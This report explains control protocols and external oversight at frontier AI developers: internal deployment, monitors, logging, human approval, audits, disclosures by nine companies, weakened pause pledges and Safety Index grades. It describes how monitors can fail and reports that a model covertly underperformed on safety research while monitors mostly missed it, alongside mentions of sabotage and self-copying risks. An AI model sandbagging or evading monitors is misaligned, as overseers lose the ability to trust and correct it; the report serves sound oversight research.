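# Control Protocols and External Oversight at Frontier AI Developers

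## What control protocols and external oversight are

Control protocols and external oversight are two ways of limiting the risk that advanced AI models pose inside the companies that build them. These companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability of the day; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also use their own models to write code and run experiments, often before the public can use them. This is usually called internal deployment. A control protocol is a set procedure, such as logging or human approval, meant to prevent or detect harm from a model even if the model's aims differ from those its developer intended. External oversight is the examination of a developer's models or practices by people it does not employ, who have some power to reach and report their own conclusions.

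### Why a model matters before its release

From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares this gap with the roughly six months for which OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before its launch. These periods of internal use seem to have shortened since GPT-4, though outsiders often do not know how long they last.

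The model's access during those weeks matters more than the number of weeks. The public gets a filtered product, but a model used inside the company may have access to training systems, safety tests, security controls and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some staff also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues worry about catastrophic misuse by insiders and about unauthorised copies of the weights, but sabotage of research is the harm most specific to internal deployment. A model that helps to write the training data or tests for its successor could pass a fault on to it, and the damage could build up over generations of models before anyone found it.

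Outsiders are not in a position to notice problems in models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that problems in a released product draw public scrutiny, and companies often respond by improving the product. Internal deployment doesn't draw this scrutiny, and legal duties apply mainly once a model is released. This gap in oversight may well widen. Developers increasingly rely on internal models for AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), and a company whose model speeds up its research has a reason to keep that model from competitors.

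These concerns apply to the newest and least filtered internal models, not to every internal chatbot. Delaney and colleagues would require a report only on systems that are riskier than anything the developer has already released because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards, or were trained in a new way that makes bad aims harder to rule out. They also doubt that internal models are easier for outsiders to steal than public ones.

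### Control, alignment training and misuse safeguards

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Developers use alignment training to prevent this by shaping the model's aims. Control adds checks on what the model does, in case this training has failed and nobody has noticed.

Delaney and colleagues borrow a scheme from criminal investigation to distinguish alignment training from control protocols. To do serious harm, a model needs the means (the capability), the motive (misaligned aims) and the opportunity (access, with nobody watching). Alignment training addresses motive, while control protocols address opportunity. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks one of the three. The argument that it lacks the means gets weaker with each new model, while the argument that it lacks the opportunity holds up best when testers regularly attack the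 controls.

Researchers disagree about how far safety arguments can rely on control in the long run. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a model's motives to become the most important, and call sole reliance on controls against a powerful misaligned model "a fragile defense". But motive is also the hardest of the three kinds of argument to measure, since models sometimes behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. For now, control is the part of a safety argument that an outsider can most easily check, because it involves definite facts, such as whether an agent has permission to change a file.

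Safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and filters on a public chatbot, address a different danger: people who want the model's help in doing harm. They do little about a model that acts badly when nobody asked it to. Employees can misuse models too, and the same log may reveal misconduct by either the employee or the model, but Delaney and colleagues treat insiders as a separate threat. They would put the details of defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because publishing them could help insiders evade them.

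### The parts of a control protocol

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI model that can read files, write code and run commands, to fix a bug in the program that assigns jobs to the company's computers. The agent changes the two files it needs to, but also edits a third, which sets who may start a job. The third edit may be a mistake or a deliberate attempt to gain access, and a control protocol has to work without anyone knowing which.

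Limited permissions act earliest. If the agent's account cannot write to the file of access rules, the edit fails and does no harm. Security engineers call this least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international report with more than a hundred contributors, lists it first among ten principles for managing AI agents. An overseer would want to know what the agent can change, whether it can widen its own access, and how much of its code goes live without a human reading it. Limited permissions also reduce usefulness more than other controls do, because an agent that does AI research needs broad access to code, training systems and computing power.

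Logging records the engineer's instructions, the agent's commands and every edit, ideally in a store that nobody can alter afterwards. It doesn't stop any action by itself, but it lets people look up later how the third file changed instead of asking the agent.

In automated monitoring, a program, often another AI model, reads this record and flags what looks wrong, such as a scheduling repair that touches access rules. Some monitors run while the agent works and can hold back an action, while others check the logs afterwards. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how many known bad actions a monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms matter because people stop reading alerts that are nearly always wrong. Casper and Mindermann warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, which may make it hard for the humans in charge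 to verify the oversight system.

With human approval, a person reviews the agent's proposed changes before they reach the live software. A colleague reads the three changed files, accepts two and sends back the third. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tracks, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model crosses one. OpenAI's framework lists human approval among its possible safeguards, either for every action by default or only when a monitor escalates. Requiring approval for every action is safer as long as reviewers can keep up. An agent that writes code faster than anyone can read it pushes a company towards reviewing only what the monitor escalates, and the quality of human review then depends on the quality of the monitor.

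Finally, a developer needs a procedure for responding to warnings, because an alert has no effect unless someone acts on it. The procedure specifies who receives the alert about the third file, how soon they must look at it, and who may stop the agent, cut its access or take the model out of internal use.

A company can test whether its controls work together. In a control evaluation, testers give a model a harmful objective and measure how often the full set of controls stops or detects its attempts. Delaney and colleagues regard the model's success rate as a direct measure of its remaining opportunity to cause harm. They add that a real breach should lower confidence in controls that looked adequate on paper.

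### Forms of external oversight

Many useful checks happen inside companies and so don't count as external oversight. Internal audit is one example, because internal auditors work for the company they check. Most listed companies have an internal audit department that gives the board assurance about how the business handles risk, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what AI developers would gain from one. The paper also notes that current external assurance largely doesn't cover the risks of internal use before release.

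External oversight varies widely in depth. In its shallower forms, raters compare what companies have published, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does with letter grades. Any outsider can do this, and no company can prevent it. The institute, a nonprofit, concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Such a rating would record that a company claims to monitor its coding agents.

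Pre-deployment testing gives outsiders access to the model itself before its public release. They might try it on hacking tasks or look for signs of deception. They learn how the model behaves in tests, not what permissions it has inside the company. Staff may already have worked with the model for weeks, since "pre-deployment" refers only to public release.

Outsiders can also review the developer's own risk report, which assesses the risk from its models and the safeguards in place. Anthropic's safety framework, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, requires at least one external reviewer when a report covers models past a set threshold for automating AI research and the company has made significant redactions. The reviewer sees a nearly unredacted version and judges whether the information is adequate and the analysis rigorous. This kind of review can cover facts that a rating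 cannot. But because the developer writes the report, a reviewer may not learn of a problem that the developer overlooked.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the company logs every action of its coding agents. Evaluation means measuring or analysing something, such as how well a monitor performs. They want auditors to look at the whole organisation because a component can work well while the system around it fails. For example, a monitor may work perfectly while nobody has the job of reading its alerts. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels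 (AALs) to grade confidence in the results, but concede that findings can go out of date within days or weeks as models and software change.

An embedded evaluator works within the developer, with access close to an employee's. The evaluator can follow up on a remark in a meeting or notice that staff don't follow a rule in the handbook. A request for documents would not reveal either. The obvious risk is that, after months among the company's staff, the evaluator will come to share their sense of what is normal.

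Government inspection with power to stop a release differs from all of these because the developer cannot note the finding and carry on. Inspection and the power to stop a release do not always go together. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, but it acted under an export-control directive that cited national security, not under a law for inspecting AI developers. Even when a government blocks a public release, the company can keep using the model internally unless the law also covers internal deployment.

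### Kinds of independence

Deep access is of little use if the evaluator cannot risk displeasing the developer. "Independent" can mean at least six things, and an evaluator may be independent in some of these senses but not others.

| Kind of independence | An evaluator has it when |
|---|---|
| Financial | it takes no money from the developer and owns no stake in it |
| Governance | neither side appoints or directs the other's leaders |
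| Commercial | its business would survive the loss of the developer's custom |
| Choice of method | it picks the questions, the tests and the pass marks |
| Access | it can see what it judges necessary, without the developer choosing item by item |
| Freedom to publish | it can report unwelcome findings without the developer's approval |

In its survey of companies, the Future of Life Institute asks separately about financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependency. This is sensible because the answers can differ. OpenAI listed the testing organisations Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as having no governance ties to it, but left all three off its list of evaluators with no financial ties.

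Strict financial independence is hard to achieve because auditing requires skilled work and the developer has the money to pay for it. Brundage and colleagues want other payment models explored urgently. In the meantime, they recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They also want auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected.

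Outside reviewers with more access tend to have less freedom to publish. A rater who works from public documents can publish anything but hasn't seen confidential information. An evaluator with inside access usually accepts a redaction right, which lets the developer remove non-public information from the evaluator's report. Redaction can be legitimate, because a full account of a company's defences would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators receive the whole report. Redaction is more worrying when the developer alone decides what is secret and nobody can tell how much has been removed.

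### Bodies inside the corporate structure, and bug bounties

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a borderline case of external oversight. In 2023, Anthropic described it as an independent body of five financially disinterested people whose special class of stock lets them elect and remove a growing share of the company's directors. When the Trust appointed Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan to the seven-member board, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. Anthropic stated in 2026 that the trustees own no equity and receive pay only for their time and service. The Trust is therefore more financially independent than many outside testers.

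It does worse on governance. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the current trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company. The board keeps the major decisions, and Anthropic does not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day ones. Sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), which makes that provision more important. The filing for the sale created five classes of common stock, with only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and considers the Trust a good governance body but "not an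 AI safety body".

The Trust does have a small part in external oversight, because its judgment that a risk report is significantly redacted can help trigger the external review described above. But choosing directors doesn't involve examining models, and Anthropic's accounts of the Trust don't assign it to test controls or publish findings, so it counts mainly as oversight of the people who run the company.

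OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the OpenAI company. Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. No outside tester has comparable power. But the committee's members are directors of the parent body, and at the restructuring most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the committee lacks governance independence almost by design. Outsiders also have no independent account of what it saw before making a decision. The committee is separate from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group whose advice the company's leadership can override. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to give up that power to override.

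A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who find and disclose faults, in this case safety problems in an AI model's behaviour. The participants are clearly outsiders. They choose their own methods, and there may be thousands of them, more than any evaluator can hire. But the company writes the rules, decides which findings qualify and pays for them. Participants normally work on the product that customers use, so they can't see the coding agent with its third file. A bounty produces a list of particular faults, and a short list may mean that the model is safe, that the rules are narrow, or that the reward is too small to attract skilled people.

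## What nine developers disclose about controls on their own AI

Outsiders can check a control only if they know it exists, and most of what they know about internal deployment comes from the developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute compared what nine developers had disclosed. OpenAI had described a working monitor in some detail. Anthropic had published a plan for much broader monitoring than it has today. Google DeepMind and Meta had promised steps that depend on their own later assessments. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had no public plan but listed its controls in the institute's survey. The institute found no public plan from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and Anthropic has since changed both its safety framework and its published safety goals.

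### Anthropic

Anthropic is aiming for what it calls "eyes on everything". Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes this as keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them. The search would look for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models, and training that departs from the constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Central logs would help with a case like the coding agent that edits a third file. One such edit looks like a slip, but the logs could show that forty agents made the same edit in a month, which would suggest that it wasn't.

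The plan is tied to a capability threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models. But the logs aren't due until 1 January 2027, and the October update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap still lists them as a goal (Anthropic, 2026).

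The Future of Life Institute describes the logs as something Anthropic has promised, but Anthropic's policy describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" and commits the company only to grading its progress in public. In October 2026 Anthropic retired one of these goals, which had included regularly checking a sample of training data against the constitution. Anthropic says the check found nothing its existing reviews had missed, so it no longer runs the check routinely. That is a sensible reason if the existing reviews are good, but outsiders can't judge whether they are.

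In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic listed internal monitoring and security controls among its current safeguards. It also hoped to improve the monitoring's coverage, which suggests that some internal use was not monitored. The company has also begun to sign the text its models produce internally, as part of a project to verify that an output comes from the intended weights and not from a tampered copy. So far the signing has caught one harmless glitch.

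Staff can start using a new model before Anthropic has finished testing its alignment. The retired goal, reproduced in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), lets the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve temporary internal deployment before the alignment audit is complete, and says the officer "usually will". The audit must follow within "a reasonable period of time", but the goal sets no number of days.

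Anthropic recommends stricter measures to the whole industry without committing itself to them. These measures include dividing up internal access, reviewing code to limit a model's opportunities for sabotage, and enforcing rules on internal use against everyone up to the chief executive. In the policy, Anthropic asks every developer to make a strong argument that its models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Asked in a survey which safeguards it requires for broad internal deployment, the company told the institute that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varies with the product, the harm and the use.

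The firmest commitment concerns risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to either follow the description or track and report notable departures. The reports must cover any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already reported, which always includes models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model is riskier. Staff may already have been using the model for some time when the company makes that decision.

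Anthropic also concedes that, past the automated-research threshold, AI systems may do much of the work behind a risk assessment and may be good at manipulating evidence. Logs that an AI analyses may be unreliable for the same reason.

### OpenAI

OpenAI uses an AI monitor to watch the coding agents its staff use. The company told the Future of Life Institute that the monitor is a frontier reasoning model set to its maximum effort. The monitor reads the entire conversation, including the agent's commands, their results and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). It raises an alert when an action seems to conflict with what the user wanted or to break OpenAI's security or compliance rules.

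OpenAI's monitor covers "all standard internal coding agent deployments". It is unclear from this wording whether it also covers non-standard agents, such as an experimental one in a research team, or internal work other than coding. The monitor also doesn't stop anything by itself. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, it currently checks actions after they happen, though a faster version could eventually check them beforehand. Until then, OpenAI needs other controls, such as limited permissions, to prevent harm.

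OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of any model that reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI reasons that a model with this much hacking skill and the ability to work alone for long periods could plausibly copy itself out of the company, or sabotage research there, if it were inclined to.

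Appendix C.2 of the framework gives four examples of such safeguards:

- a monitoring AI that supervises the agent's actions
- human approval of actions
- reasoning that humans can read and that faithfully reflects what the model is doing
- a log that nobody can edit, with later automated checks for signs of harm

The coding-agent monitor puts the first into practice and relies on the third. But OpenAI calls all four illustrative, so it could meet its own standard in other ways. An outsider who knows a model is rated High still doesn't know which of the four apply to it.

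In the survey, OpenAI wrote that it was "accelerating work across evaluations, safeguards, and operating procedures" for internal deployment. It also disclosed that outside tests had ended only after broad internal deployment had begun. The institute wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before broad internal deployment begins.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, sets a level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. When a model reaches that level, the company will consider high-risk internal deployments in its risk assessment. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. The level is meant as an early warning. The framework treats a model's ability to do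 AI research separately, with a threshold for severe harm.

This promise depends on a conclusion that the company itself must reach. The framework gives one example of a safeguard and no rule for what counts as unacceptable. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. In the survey, the company described its framework as fully implemented, by which it meant everything required by the policy "and the risks we have detected". On that reading, a safeguard for internal use counts as implemented if no assessment has yet shown that it is needed.

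Meta commits to reporting on risks from internal use, but not to a particular control. Under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, also revised in April 2026, Meta will regularly assess whether internal use of its frontier models could cause a catastrophe. It will give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate" in an internal-use risk report, and will send faster updates if capabilities rise at an unprecedented rate. The report will draw on monitoring and on tests tied to specific dangers of internal deployment, so Meta must do some monitoring to write it. But Meta doesn't describe the monitoring or connect it directly with misalignment.

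Meta's revised framework adds loss of control as a risk, with two scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. It also lists broader concerns, such as models that copy themselves or acquire resources on their own, but does not bind Meta to assess or reduce them. Authorities that receive Meta's reports could learn more about its internal use of AI than the public can learn about any other developer's, depending on how often Meta judges a report "appropriate".

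### Z.ai and the developers with no public plan

Z.ai's survey answers list more controls than some of the published frameworks do. For broad internal deployment, Z.ai says it requires filters against misuse and logs of every input and output, kept for at least 30 days. It analyses all internal interactions for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. It also monitors outputs live and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious ones. Z.ai did not select the only other safeguard listed in the survey question, which was time-limited access to helpful-only models for staff with a research need.

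The company also reported that within the past year it held an emergency drill and successfully tested rolling a model back everywhere, including inside the company. It acknowledges that its requirements are less strict for internal deployment than for release. These claims come from multiple-choice answers, and no document shows how the controls work or when they took effect. Z.ai says its safety centre has "10+" technical staff and works on immediate product safety.

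xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has had a risk management framework since August 2025. It names "Internal AI Usage" among the subjects on which xAI intends to publish information, possibly redacted, but the institute found no plan for monitoring or controlling that use. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral sent no answers and have no published safety framework. They may still have controls. Z.ai would look just like them if it had ignored the survey.

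| Developer | Measure | Status | Trigger | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Central logs of critical development work, analysed by AI | Promised as a goal for 1 January 2027 | Automated-research threshold | Anthropic, roadmap, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Internal monitoring and security controls | In use, with coverage to improve | None stated | Anthropic, risk update, April 2026 |
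| Anthropic | Divided access, code review, rules binding all staff | Recommended to the industry | High-stakes misalignment or automated research | Anthropic, policy 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | AI monitor over internal coding agents | In use | None; covers all "standard" deployments | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | AI supervision, human approval, readable reasoning, uneditable logs | Illustrative | "High" cybersecurity capability and large-scale internal deployment | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
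| Google DeepMind | Extra safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring | Promised | Assessment finds internal risk unacceptable | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Internal-use risk reports to authorities | Promised "as appropriate" | Regular assessment; faster if capabilities jump | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
| Z.ai | Full logging, analysis of all interactions, live monitoring | In use, according to its survey answers | Broad internal deployment | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
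| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public plan found | None | None | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |

### The Chinese regulatory setting

US and European readers tend to expect a safety-minded company to publish its own framework. Chinese companies work under binding laws, technical standards and policy guidance. The Future of Life Institute summarizes these for its reviewers so that they don't judge every company by Western norms.

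However, the institute found only guidance on the control of advanced AI, with no binding national or local rules, voluntary standards or draft regulations. In the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, China's internet regulator calls for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that could threaten humanity's survival. Premier Li Qiang has also said that AI must remain a tool under human control. The institute interprets such statements as a broad direction for future regulation.

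DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have also signed Chinese industry commitments from July 2025. Signatories agree to set up a response system for infrastructure security incidents, with clear lines of responsibility, and to disclose their safety governance measures. One of the institute's reviewers criticized the commitments as "generic". In Europe, Mistral has similarly signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit without publishing a framework.

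A developer that says little publicly may still disclose information to the state. Z.ai told the institute that its written policy requires it to notify a regulator promptly if tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. If that is accurate, Z.ai commits to more than OpenAI, which has no written requirement to notify any outside body in that case. Notifying a regulator doesn't inform the public, though, and employees are less likely to do so in China, which has no regulatory framework to protect whistleblowers.

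### How four companies weakened their pledges to pause

A pledge to pause sets out what a developer will do if its controls are not good enough. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes this as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next capability level.

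Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has or will soon have such a model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race where one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it confirmed in April that it remains free to do so.

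Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if one stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

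The argument is stronger against an actual pause than against a pledge to pause. A unilateral pause might well do little good, but a public pledge can influence competitors and legislators even if it never takes effect. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The old pledge was also easier to check, because an outsider could compare a new model's safeguards with those listed for its level, whereas the new pledge depends on what Anthropic believes about its competitors.

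In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company can change the policy at any time, so the whole arrangement rests on trust. Anthropic could change the old policy too, which is why it could remove the pledge. The new version adds one internal check, which requires Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the risk report if the company goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks anyway.

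OpenAI's earlier framework allowed deployment only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or below. The 2025 version's rule on development requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The more important change is a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust its requirements", in the institute's wording, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason is close to Anthropic's, but OpenAI has kept a condition for halting development that doesn't depend on having a lead.

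Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to pause over successive versions of its framework. In the first version, the company wrote that "we would put on hold further deployment or development" if its safeguards fell behind. Under the second, a response plan "may involve" such a hold, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no commitment to pause. In its 2026 revision, Meta changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the Critical threshold and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the High threshold. The institute gives no explanation from either company. One reviewer saw a pattern across all the developers, in which strict rules stop applying once competitors don't follow them. The institute warns that this encourages a race to the bottom.

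In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. As the institute describes these statements, several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

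Now that the unconditional pledges are gone, more depends on the controls themselves. A developer with inadequate controls used to be publicly committed to halting, at least on paper, but in many cases it is now committed to an assessment and further safeguards instead.

### Evidence that the controls work

Only OpenAI has given substantial figures on a control in daily use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

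The low count is reassuring about ordinary behaviour but less so about scheming, since a model that schemed competently would try to hide it. OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction its employees had separately reported, along with some they had not. This comparison can't reveal cases that both missed, and OpenAI would need a control evaluation for those.

Two later findings weaken the case for relying on monitors. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The second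 finding affects both OpenAI, whose monitor reads the chain of thought, and Google DeepMind, which names chain-of-thought monitoring as its example of an extra safeguard.

Anthropic has disclosed cases in which a control did not cover what it was supposed to. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that a safeguard against misuse had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another case from the company's report, in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

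It would be a mistake to rank the companies by these admissions, which make Anthropic look worse than companies that have disclosed nothing, because a developer that reports a gap has at least found it. The admissions also show that a published description of a control is weak evidence that the control runs everywhere it should.

The companies' own accounts of their progress add little. In the survey, OpenAI described its framework as still "in progress" a year after publishing it. Anthropic and Meta called theirs substantially implemented without listing what was missing. The nonprofit evaluator METR has used inside information to test some claims of this kind at four developers, but for the other companies the public has to rely on the companies' own statements.

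## The AI Safety Index and how it grades control and oversight

The Future of Life Institute gathered these disclosures for its AI Safety Index, a report card on AI companies that it publishes twice a year. The summer 2026 edition runs to more than 120 pages, two of which contain the evidence on internal controls. News stories mostly report the letter grades, which seem to depend very little on a company's controls or on outside checks.

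As of late August, the July edition was the latest on the Future of Life Institute's website. The previous winter edition came out in December 2025, so the next one may come out soon.

### How a company gets its grade

The institute started from the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It looked for companies that had the most capable models and were still investing in new ones, and it required at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. That gave nine companies. Mistral, the only European one, was new to the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

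Staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (six indicators), Current Harms (nine), Safety Frameworks (four), Existential Safety (four), Governance and Accountability (four) and Information Sharing (ten). They used public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing and three about internal deployment.

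On 3 June the institute sent the evidence to seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter per domain. A short written scale describes each grade. Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer could treat one as decisive and ignore another.

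The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Reviewers grade whole domains, so no company has a grade for its internal controls alone.

### The scores

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 score | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety |
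|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.31 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.08 | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.12 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.17 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 1.02 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

Existential Safety is the weakest domain. It covers how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. On the written scale, a D in this domain means "vague or incomplete plans for alignment and control". A C in Risk Assessment means partial assessments with little input from outsiders.

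The institute calculates each company's overall score from exact domain averages rather than the rounded letter grades it publishes, so averaging the letters gives a slightly different result. Anthropic's six domain grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but the institute reports 2.66. The institute also appears to round the letters down. For all nine companies, the average of the six letters is lower than the reported score, which would be very unlikely if the institute rounded to the nearest letter.

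Rounding probably also explains why OpenAI has a C in the report's table of scores and a C+ in the text beside it. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it gets a C if the institute rounds down and a C+ if it rounds to the nearest grade. The C fits the other grades better, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C.

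OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the winter, so its apparent downgrade reflects a fall of 0.03 points. A single reviewer could account for most of that. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, its overall score falls by 1/42, or about 0.024. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, Robert Trager of Oxford. Small changes like this one aren't good evidence that a company's behaviour has changed. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss this way, although its F is only 0.05 points below a D-.

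The change in Risk Assessment is larger than the overall scores suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a C+ now. Part of the reason may be that none of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial is a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do harm. Anthropic had run these trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, the model reviewed. The institute names OpenAI as the new leader in Risk Assessment, although three companies share the same letter grade in the table.

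### The three indicators on control and oversight

Three of the 37 indicators deal directly with control protocols or external oversight.

The indicator on internal monitoring and control belongs to Existential Safety. The institute uses it to assess whether companies have "technical controls and protocols to detect and prevent model misalignment during internal use". It looks for concrete plans tied to capability thresholds, published methods for control evaluations, and procedures for investigating a model that may be scheming. It doesn't count general statements about monitoring, or monitoring research that the company has no stated plan to use.

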